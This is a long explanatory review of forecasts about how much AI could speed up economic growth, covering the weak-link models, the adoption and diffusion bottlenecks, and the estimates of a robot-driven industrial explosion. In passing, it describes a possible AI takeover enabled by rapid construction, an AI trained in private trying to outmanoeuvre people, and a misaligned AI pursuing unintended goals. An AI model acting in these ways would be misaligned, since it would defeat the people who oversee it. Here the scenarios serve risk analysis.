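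Jones also argues from experience that θ is low. A computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem without making drug design much faster overall. These examples are consistent with strong bottlenecks, but they cannot show whether θ is −1 or −1/2. If a task takes up a tenth of the budget, making it infinitely productive speeds up progress by 23% if θ is −1 and by 37% if θ is −1/2, and nobody measures scientific progress accurately enough to tell the difference.

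Jones expects how much AI speeds up progress to vary between fields. It could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. In drug development and particle physics, experiments make up a large share of the work, so even a superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Even when research in one field speeds up, a second set of bottlenecks in the rest of the economy may delay its benefits. Cheaper solar panels, for example, do not bring cheap electricity until someone installs them and connects them to the grid.

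The Stanford economist Charles Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti have studied these bottlenecks, which they call weak links because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. In a working paper with the same title, he points out that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damaging one link can be enough to do great harm.

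Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use σ (sigma) to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task. A σ of 1/2 is the same as a θ of −1. Their main estimates use a σ of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks stronger than Benjamin Jones's. They base this value on a large body of research into how easily firms swap machines for workers, which almost always finds values below 1. One review of these studies puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers give estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

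Computers provide further evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing than they used to, but its price has dropped so much that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

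Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to ask how much richer the United States would be with unlimited free software. If the tasks that software does now account for a share *s* of the economy, making them infinitely productive multiplies total output by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the economy. With σ = 1/2, the exponent is 1 and unlimited software raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. With σ = 0.3, it raises output by less than 1%. The gain is small because people still have to grow food, build houses and care for the sick. If software did that work, for example by controlling robots, AI would be taking over new tasks and the 2% figure would no longer apply.

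They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which makes up a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. This seems very low partly because the calculation holds all other inputs fixed, so the millions of office workers no longer needed in their old jobs don't take up other work. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, those jobs would have twice the labour but no extra machinery, and the same model would give a rise of nearly 50%. The true figure probably lies in between, because an accountant cannot quickly become a good electrician.

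### Two simulations of future growth

The argument so far assumes that AI takes over a fixed set of tasks. In practice, machines gradually spread to new ones, and Jones and Tonetti find that this has been the main source of growth. If American firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for any task that people did in 1950, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

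Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which this process speeds itself up. Automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, the same gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US businesses since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

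In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes cannot be infinite, so growth at that point is too fast for the model to describe. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion "notably slow", because it cannot happen until machines have taken over the last weak links.

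The two paths differ because automation and research reinforce each other more strongly in the fast simulation. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of this feedback as 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one, and growth explodes if it is above 1. In the slow simulation, which falls just below that threshold, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but so gradually that people alive today would notice little of it.

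These forecasts rest on a shaky measurement. To estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different decades. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put the slow simulation's gain by 2060 at 19% in January and 13% in March. The slides from Jones's May talk give about 15% and raise growth in the fast simulation to 13% by 2040.

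### Would research go to the bottlenecks?

The economist Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the January version is a good account of past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. His most important objection is that, in the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, so the tasks that are hardest to automate stay just as far behind the rest. In reality, a company that removed a bottleneck could make a lot of money, so Coey expects firms to aim their research at those tasks. The objection also applies to the March version, which has the same feature.

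Under Benjamin Jones's formula, if AI had already taken over 90% of human research tasks, making it better at those tasks could raise the rate of progress to at most 225 times today's. If AI also took over half of the remaining 10%, that limit would rise to 900 times.

But businesses have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first, and they measure the automation rate over a period when firms were already trying to do this. Targeted research can also be slow. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Companies then spent billions of dollars on driving, a single task with an obvious reward, yet Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to get this far. Human engineers did most of that work. AI researchers might have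 done it sooner, but they would still have needed to test cars on real roads to find the rare situations that the cars handle badly.

Coey has four other objections. The model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI much faster than it improves other technology. It assumes that research will keep turning effort into ideas as it has in the past, although AI may help scientists search old work and choose better experiments. It has no "digital workers", whose numbers could grow as fast as companies pay for them, while human labour grows slowly. Finally, the model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, so better machines never help a person do a bottleneck task faster. But a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes has more time for patients, even though no machine has taken over her job.

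Each of these changes would probably speed up growth, but nobody can say by how much without building them into a model. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them. Digital workers also add less to the model than they seem to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines do any task they can do more cheaply than people. The effect of digital workers depends on which tasks they could do, so a million AI accountants would not shorten a building project that is waiting for electricians.

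The blog Bayesian Investor made this point about physical work in July, arguing that weak links will matter much less once general-purpose robots can replace human labour. Its author expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, but accepts that other shortages, such as energy, would remain. The slow simulation implies that machines will not match people at general labour until the 2040s or later. The author thinks this difference in timing explains almost all of the disagreement about growth.

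## The view that institutions and adoption set the pace

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are mostly tasks that machines cannot yet do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the people and organisations that have to put the machines to use are a more persistent limit. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

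Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that follows, which may require organisations, laws and habits to change. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from the law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

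In slides he presented under the same title, Narayanan lists different speed limits for each stage and divides adoption and diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same approaches | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, not just most of the time | Studies of how much it helps users |
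| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, and safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Automating AI research would mainly speed up the process in the first row. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove the other limits by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the system. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

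### Where the time goes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as published in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, draws on their survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these uses rely on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that might arise. But simple methods often predict such behaviour about as well as complex ones, so some organisations may have had little to gain by switching.

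They also cite a tool from the hospital software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which the tool could not know in advance. A careful reasoner could have caught that mistake by reading the list of inputs. Other faults appear only when a hospital runs a tool alongside its doctors and waits for enough patients to fall ill.

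Liability also slows adoption. A doctor who acts on bad advice from a chatbot can face a malpractice suit, so doctors have good reason to start with low-risk uses such as transcribing notes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but the law on who pays for a mistake does not change with each new model.

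Finally, developers learn from how people use their products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, while developers of self-driving cars had to learn from driving on real roads before making each new version. If every improvement has to wait for people to use the previous version, slow adoption also slows innovation.

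### Forty years to electrify the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use.

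Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in a factory to about a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers then proposed dividing machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Only when every machine had its own motor could owners remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

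The table combines Devine's figures with horsepower data from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose 28% in the first twenty years and 72% in the next ten. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) link the surge to a new way of running factories based on electricity. The surge reached almost every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. IMF (2025) research describes a similar delay with steam, which required workers to move into factories.

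Reorganisation explains only part of the forty-year delay. Devine notes that in 1891 steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power, because large steam engines were efficient and the young electricity companies often could not supply enough. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, found that factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and that those that did raised their productivity relative to those that did not. Many owners were therefore waiting for power lines and loans rather than a better factory layout. Firms today can reach AI over their existing internet connections, so this part of the delay should be much shorter.

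In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) considers electrification a good comparison for AI but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded after about ten years, so a long wait for productivity gains does not guarantee that they will be large.

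### The position in late 2026

AI improved very quickly in the eighteen months after the essay came out, and Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasise that more. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than technical progress will.

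They place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and the other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. They put many AI company leaders in the first camp and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* for the prediction of a century's progress in a few years. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who devotes much of his essay to what would slow AI down.

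Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the 2025 essay barely discussed. They plan to test it with long, messy tasks rather than tasks a computer can mark. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This fits the evidence that agents do much worse on work that is hard to check, though they are improving at that work too.

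The most important change for forecasting is that they treat bottlenecks as problems to work on. If a slow clinical trial holds up a drug, they want to ask how regulators could test drugs faster. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. The 2025 essay already made some recommendations, including strict rules on dangerous uses of AI. Its forecast of slow change therefore depends on people keeping some limits on adoption, which a government that wanted faster change could remove.

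### Does ability itself depend on adoption?

AI companies might still build a superintelligence in private while the rest of the world is slow to use their products. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), the writer Tom Reed argued that they could not do this quickly, because AI systems become good only at what they can practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

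Reed argues that models learned programming quickly because the internet holds huge amounts of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No public archive records, step by step, how people close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group.

He then considers whether an isolated AI could simulate the practice it needs. One difficulty is knowing whether the simulation is any good. Reed notes that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A system that trained only against such graders would improve more at passing tests than at the job. He adds a more speculative point, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that even a clever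 simulator could not work out how customers will respond to a new product, because that information doesn't exist until they decide whether to buy it.

Cotra's reply is that future systems will need far fewer examples. Reed doubts this, partly because researchers he cites attribute most of the recent gains in AI performance per unit of computing to better data rather than better algorithms. He also argues that learning a thousand times more from each example makes no difference where no data exists.

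That is correct for a system confined to a data centre, but a system that starts work creates its own examples. Suppose it takes 10,000 sales calls to learn to sell a product well. An AI that learns ten times as much from each call needs 1,000, and a hundred copies that pool what they learn could make ten calls each in a day. Where attempts are easy and frequent, the bottleneck that Reed describes might last days. It is much more serious for skills that people can rarely test. For example, the United States elects a president only every four years, however many copies of an AI are running.

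Pooling also depends on AI being able to learn well on the job. Reed thinks researchers could not perfect this ability without testing it on a wide range of real problems, just as evolution shaped human learning through varied experience. But AI companies already have customers, and Reed accepts that they could also run whole businesses themselves. Conversations with customers give them a lot of data, although the conversations seldom show whether a chatbot's advice worked.

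Reed supports his case with arguments and analogies, not experiments, and he calls part of it a guess. If he is right, an AI that had trained in private and then tried to outmanoeuvre people would do badly at first. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where his weeks of planning fail within minutes of facing real opponents. An AI with better learning skills might recover faster than he does.

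### How far AI has spread, and how deep

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely because they count different things. In February, fewer than one in five US business establishments were using AI, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that an index from the payments company Ramp had passed 50% by the middle of the year. Ramp counts its own customers that pay for AI, and its customers lean towards technology firms. The highest figure, 89% of organisations, comes from research cited in a Turkish column, Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, and includes any organisation that uses AI in at least one area.

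The figures are much lower for deeper use. In the same research, only 6% of organisations said AI contributed at least 5% of their operating profit. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 37% reported that AI made any contribution to operating profit. A PwC survey cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents daily.

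The research that Onedio describes somewhat supports the comparison with factories. About three quarters of the firms with strong results had redesigned their workflows after adopting AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. The redesign may not have caused the results, since well-run firms may be better at both. Reorganising also costs money before it brings returns, and US manufacturers that adopted AI did worse on average at first and better later.

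AI use can deepen very quickly in the right conditions, as it did among OpenAI's researchers between June and October. They know the tools well, can often check the results by computer, and don't need approval from an outside regulator, all advantages that a hospital lacks.

AI's effect on productivity depends on how much people use it, not just on how many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that people were 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. If they used it for half of all working hours with the same gain, productivity would rise by 12.5%.

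Those figures are more than two years old, and AI has improved and become more widely used since. Economists disagree about whether the effect is visible in national statistics yet. The commentator Richard Hanania wrote in November, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI had been right, which made the lack of disruption more puzzling. Narayanan and Kapoor's account easily explains that lack, but so does the possibility that AI only recently became good enough to matter.

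### The AI industry waits too

AI companies have plenty of money, the best models and every reason to hurry, but they too have to wait for other organisations. In *The market is mispricing the real bottleneck in AI*, Muchena (2026) points out that the obstacle varies by region. It may be chips or memory in one, and transformers, grid connections or permission to build in another.

The International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook lists slow grid connections among the limits on data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. New power stations also face queues. A typical US power project that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

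Some companies have found ways around the queue. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, by using an empty factory and running gas turbines on site while it waited for more grid power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find alternative routes like this, but here human managers did it with a great deal of money. The wait for a particular connection is also a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because companies can build elsewhere. The agency still expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030.

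### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that buyers may have used them for many more hours. They also give little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because the number of users then took about a year to double. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

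*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to the essay, suggests that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and these took off within years. Its author also notes that a survey of adults misses the AI that businesses build into their own software, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how powerful AI will eventually be.

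A more fundamental reply is that AI could do its own adapting. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might fit itself to an existing job, much as a new employee does. It could read the firm's documents, ask colleagues how things work and use the same software they do. Each copy would then start with everything the first one had learned, so a firm would have to train it only once.

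Firms still need help putting current AI systems to use. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working. Better AI should reduce that work, but it would do less about liability or the time it takes to earn a firm's trust.

Competition may also speed up adoption. If one firm can do the same work for half the price, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Second Thoughts mentions competition from start-ups, countries with few regulations and companies that disregard the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. The North Carolina factories show that early adopters can gain an advantage, but also that slower firms can survive for many years. In medicine or aviation, a new competitor needs the same licences as the old ones. If regulators relaxed these requirements, the delay would shrink considerably.

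AI can also speed up paperwork by drafting applications, checking them for errors and summarising them for officials. Suppose the two months of approvals for the filtration plant consist of two weeks of reading by officials and six weeks for a fixed public objection period and the wait for the next council meeting. If AI cut the reading to an hour, it would save about two weeks. To save more, the council would have to change its timetable. AI also makes applications and objections easier to write, so officials might have more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor already see this in legal services and scientific research, where competitors use the time they save to produce more work and try to outdo each other.

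The twelve-month plan ends when the first plant is running. If the regulator then requires a year of results before allowing the process anywhere else, reaching the second plant takes 24 months. Making design a hundred times faster cuts this to about 20 months, a speed-up of 1.2, compared with 1.49 for the first plant alone. Skipping all three rounds of tests as well cuts the total to 17 months, 12 of which the firm would spend waiting for the first plant's results.

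## The view that automated industry starts slowly and then compounds

A firm that wanted a thousand filtration plants instead of two would run short of building crews, pumps and steel long before it ran short of designs. It could buy more machines, but it would need people to operate them, and factories cannot make workers. If AI-controlled robots could do every job involved in making more robots, including mining, power generation and construction, the supply of workers would no longer limit production. Each factory could help build the next, and output would grow faster and faster. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. They accept that physical steps would slow an AI down at first, but expect industry to double repeatedly once robots can make more robots without human workers.

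Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that faster construction could bring an AI takeover forward, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the piece a rough research note.

### People directed by AI

Forethought expects AI to master thinking before physical work. A newly trained model can run as millions of copies almost immediately, while building millions of robots would take years after the first good one. It expects physical growth to then go through three stages: people work under AI direction, then robot factories run without people, and finally very small machines build almost anything.

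In the first stage, a builder might wear a camera and microphone so that an AI could watch and give advice during the work. The AI could also coordinate thousands of workers and change the plan when a delivery failed. Forethought estimates the gain in output by multiplying three factors. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best would double output, running all firms as well as the top ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten. According to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this gain should come within a few years.

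The threefold gain from better management is the largest factor, and it looks too high. Damon Binder, who works on catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The best American plants produce about 50% more than average ones from the same inputs, and Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could change, such as management and software.

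The extra workers would also need more materials and equipment, just as twice as many builders can put up twice as many walls only if they have twice as many bricks, mixers and cranes. A gain of two or three times is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold gain, though even a doubling would be large, since it normally takes 35 years at 2% growth.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought measures how fast the robot factories grow by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years, although Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production now doubles about every three years on average. Forethought uses two methods to estimate the doubling time for robots that build themselves.

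The first divides the value of manufacturers' machines and buildings by what they produce in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, but official statistics put US manufacturing output in the trillions. The slip does not affect the ratio.)

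Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio ignores wages, but factories without people could run day and night. Forethought thinks adjusting the estimate for these factors would leave it roughly unchanged. It also guesses that superhuman management would make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time from the two years the data alone give to a year or less.

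New equipment would start producing before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months. But equipment wears out, and manufacturers rely on mines and power stations whose capital is not part of the $5.4 trillion. Both would lengthen the doubling time.

The second estimate starts from the price of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and would double that by matching the most productive workers. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

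Five months is too short, because the robot's price covers only a small share of the factory's cost. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled in one year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in that year, so the factory's part of the robot's cost would be ten times as high. Suppose that part is $20,000 of the $100,000 price. With a one-year doubling, the robot's true cost would be $280,000, slightly more than it earns in a year. Its earnings would match its cost at a doubling time of about 13 months, or about 19 months if the factory accounts for half of the price.

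Building faster also costs more, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Forethought concludes that these two costs raise the estimated doubling time to one to two years. It then assumes that half the cost of a robot is human thinking that AI could do almost for free, which brings the estimate back down to about a year or less.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since both assume that machines work around the clock and that AI makes them at least twice as productive. The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, while its appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate fits the precedents better. With people doing the work, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

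### What an input-output table records

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces these rough ratios with a calculation covering the whole supply chain. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder uses input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining a dollar of aluminium requires. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

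The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy. Suppose an economy with a single product makes $100 of goods a year with $80 of equipment. It uses up $45 of the goods as materials and energy, and needs $7 to replace worn-out equipment. If people consume nothing, $48 is left to add to the $80 of equipment, so the economy can grow by 60% a year.

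With many industries, the calculation has to balance for every product at once:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output, *g* is the growth rate, *A* gives the materials and energy used up per dollar of output, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output. Most mixes of industries would soon run short of something. Von Neumann's method finds the mix that can sustain the fastest growth without a shortage.

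The calculation uses fixed recipes, so extra steel cannot make up for missing electricity. This makes its bottlenecks stricter than those in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links. Growth is still fast because machines can make more of every input, including the robots that replace workers.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds complications in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The figures assume that factories run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

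| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of one month for equipment, six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's August article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of its output, which matches the rate before the extra mining costs and delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most investment replaces things that wear out. Building more factories is of little use without workers to run them.

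The results vary little by country. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and found an average doubling time of about 1.3 years, the same as for the United States. The price of robots has a larger effect. In the series, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 when factories keep today's hours, although the August article claims that this change would not significantly affect growth.

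### The slow start

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Construction and machinery make up nearly 37% of output in that mix, but about 6% of American output today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the United States could shift to that mix if it automated all work but kept living standards at today's level.

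Machinery and metals double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder finds that electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. If every plant ran day and night and new buildings were ready immediately, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but realistic building delays bring it back to about four. If people also consumed most of the output and delays averaged a year, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

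Taking apart existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

Binder allows half a year for new buildings, which is optimistic for electricity. The typical American power project takes almost five years to go from grid application to opening, longer than his first doubling. Rules cause part of this delay, so a government could shorten it in an emergency.

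Robot numbers grow faster than electricity generation, and Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. At about one kilowatt each, 20 million robots would need 20 gigawatts, or roughly 1.5% of American generating capacity, plus power for the computers that control them. Building robot factories would therefore delay an AI that needed a large robot workforce but not a larger economy more than building power stations would.

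### Would each doubling be faster than the last?

Binder bases his calculation on the production methods of 2017, which he thinks makes it conservative because firms chose those methods when labour was expensive. An automated factory would not need offices, canteens or vehicles with driver's cabs. It could also use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when industry doubles every year. With such changes, the third part of the series estimates a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. Binder is more confident about the savings from removing people than about the rest.

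Forethought expects new technology to shorten the doublings further, because in many industries costs fall as total production rises. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of making a robot halved, which would double their growth rate. If this happened every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed, so growth would hit physical limits before then.

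Binder applied the method to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then, even though technology improved enormously. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers but needed less machinery per ton of steel. Since then, industry has mostly learned to save labour by using more machines. An automated economy would have strong reason to use less machinery instead, but past falls in cost do not show how quickly it could learn to do so.

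Building delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose each dollar of equipment makes *a* dollars of new equipment a year, and the new equipment takes τ (tau) years to start working. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* · e^(−*g*τ).

If equipment produces its own value in new equipment each year, but new equipment starts working half a year after its parts are made, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.70 a year. Making the equipment twice as productive raises this rate only to 1.13. For the stock to double every month, each dollar of equipment would have to produce more than 500 dollars of new equipment a year. Very fast growth therefore requires new machines to be ready almost as soon as their parts are.

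Forethought's third stage relies on small machines for this reason. Small things are generally quicker to build, and small organisms reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the limit for robots. A reader of Binder's series estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a workshop a fifth of normal size, since many industrial processes speed up as machines shrink, but noted that ovens and electric motors do not.

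Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but they copy only themselves. A machine that drives an industrial explosion would also have to make everything else the economy needs. Forethought suggests that tiny machines could first multiply and then switch to building larger ones, but nobody has designed such a machine. Designing one would take the same kind of invention as the molecular nanotechnology that Ajeya Cotra expects, and the same doubts apply.

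### Human services and the last few tasks

Many economists expect much slower growth, partly because they measure something different. The research institute RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it fully replaces them, and found that growth in gross domestic product (GDP) averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the second. GDP values everything at its price, so if machines made goods almost free, a thousandfold increase in goods might add little to it. People would spend more on things they still wanted from other people, such as childcare and live music. Binder accepts this but counts physical output instead, because limits on childcare don't limit steel production. Physical output is also the better measure for judging danger, since an army's strength depends on how many drones it has, not on what they cost.

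Another reader of the series asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Consumers would not, but governments in an arms race might want as many weapons as they could get. A misaligned AI, meaning one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, would not need customers.

Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument is a more serious objection, because physical production could still depend on a few tasks that only people can do. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when 95% of the work is automated. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

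The reply works if most people can do the remaining task. Many people could learn to install cables in a year or two, but very few could learn to repair the machines that print computer chips in that time, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. The limit on production also falls quickly as people have to do a larger share of the tasks. If people still did one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, and less if teachers and nurses stayed in their jobs.

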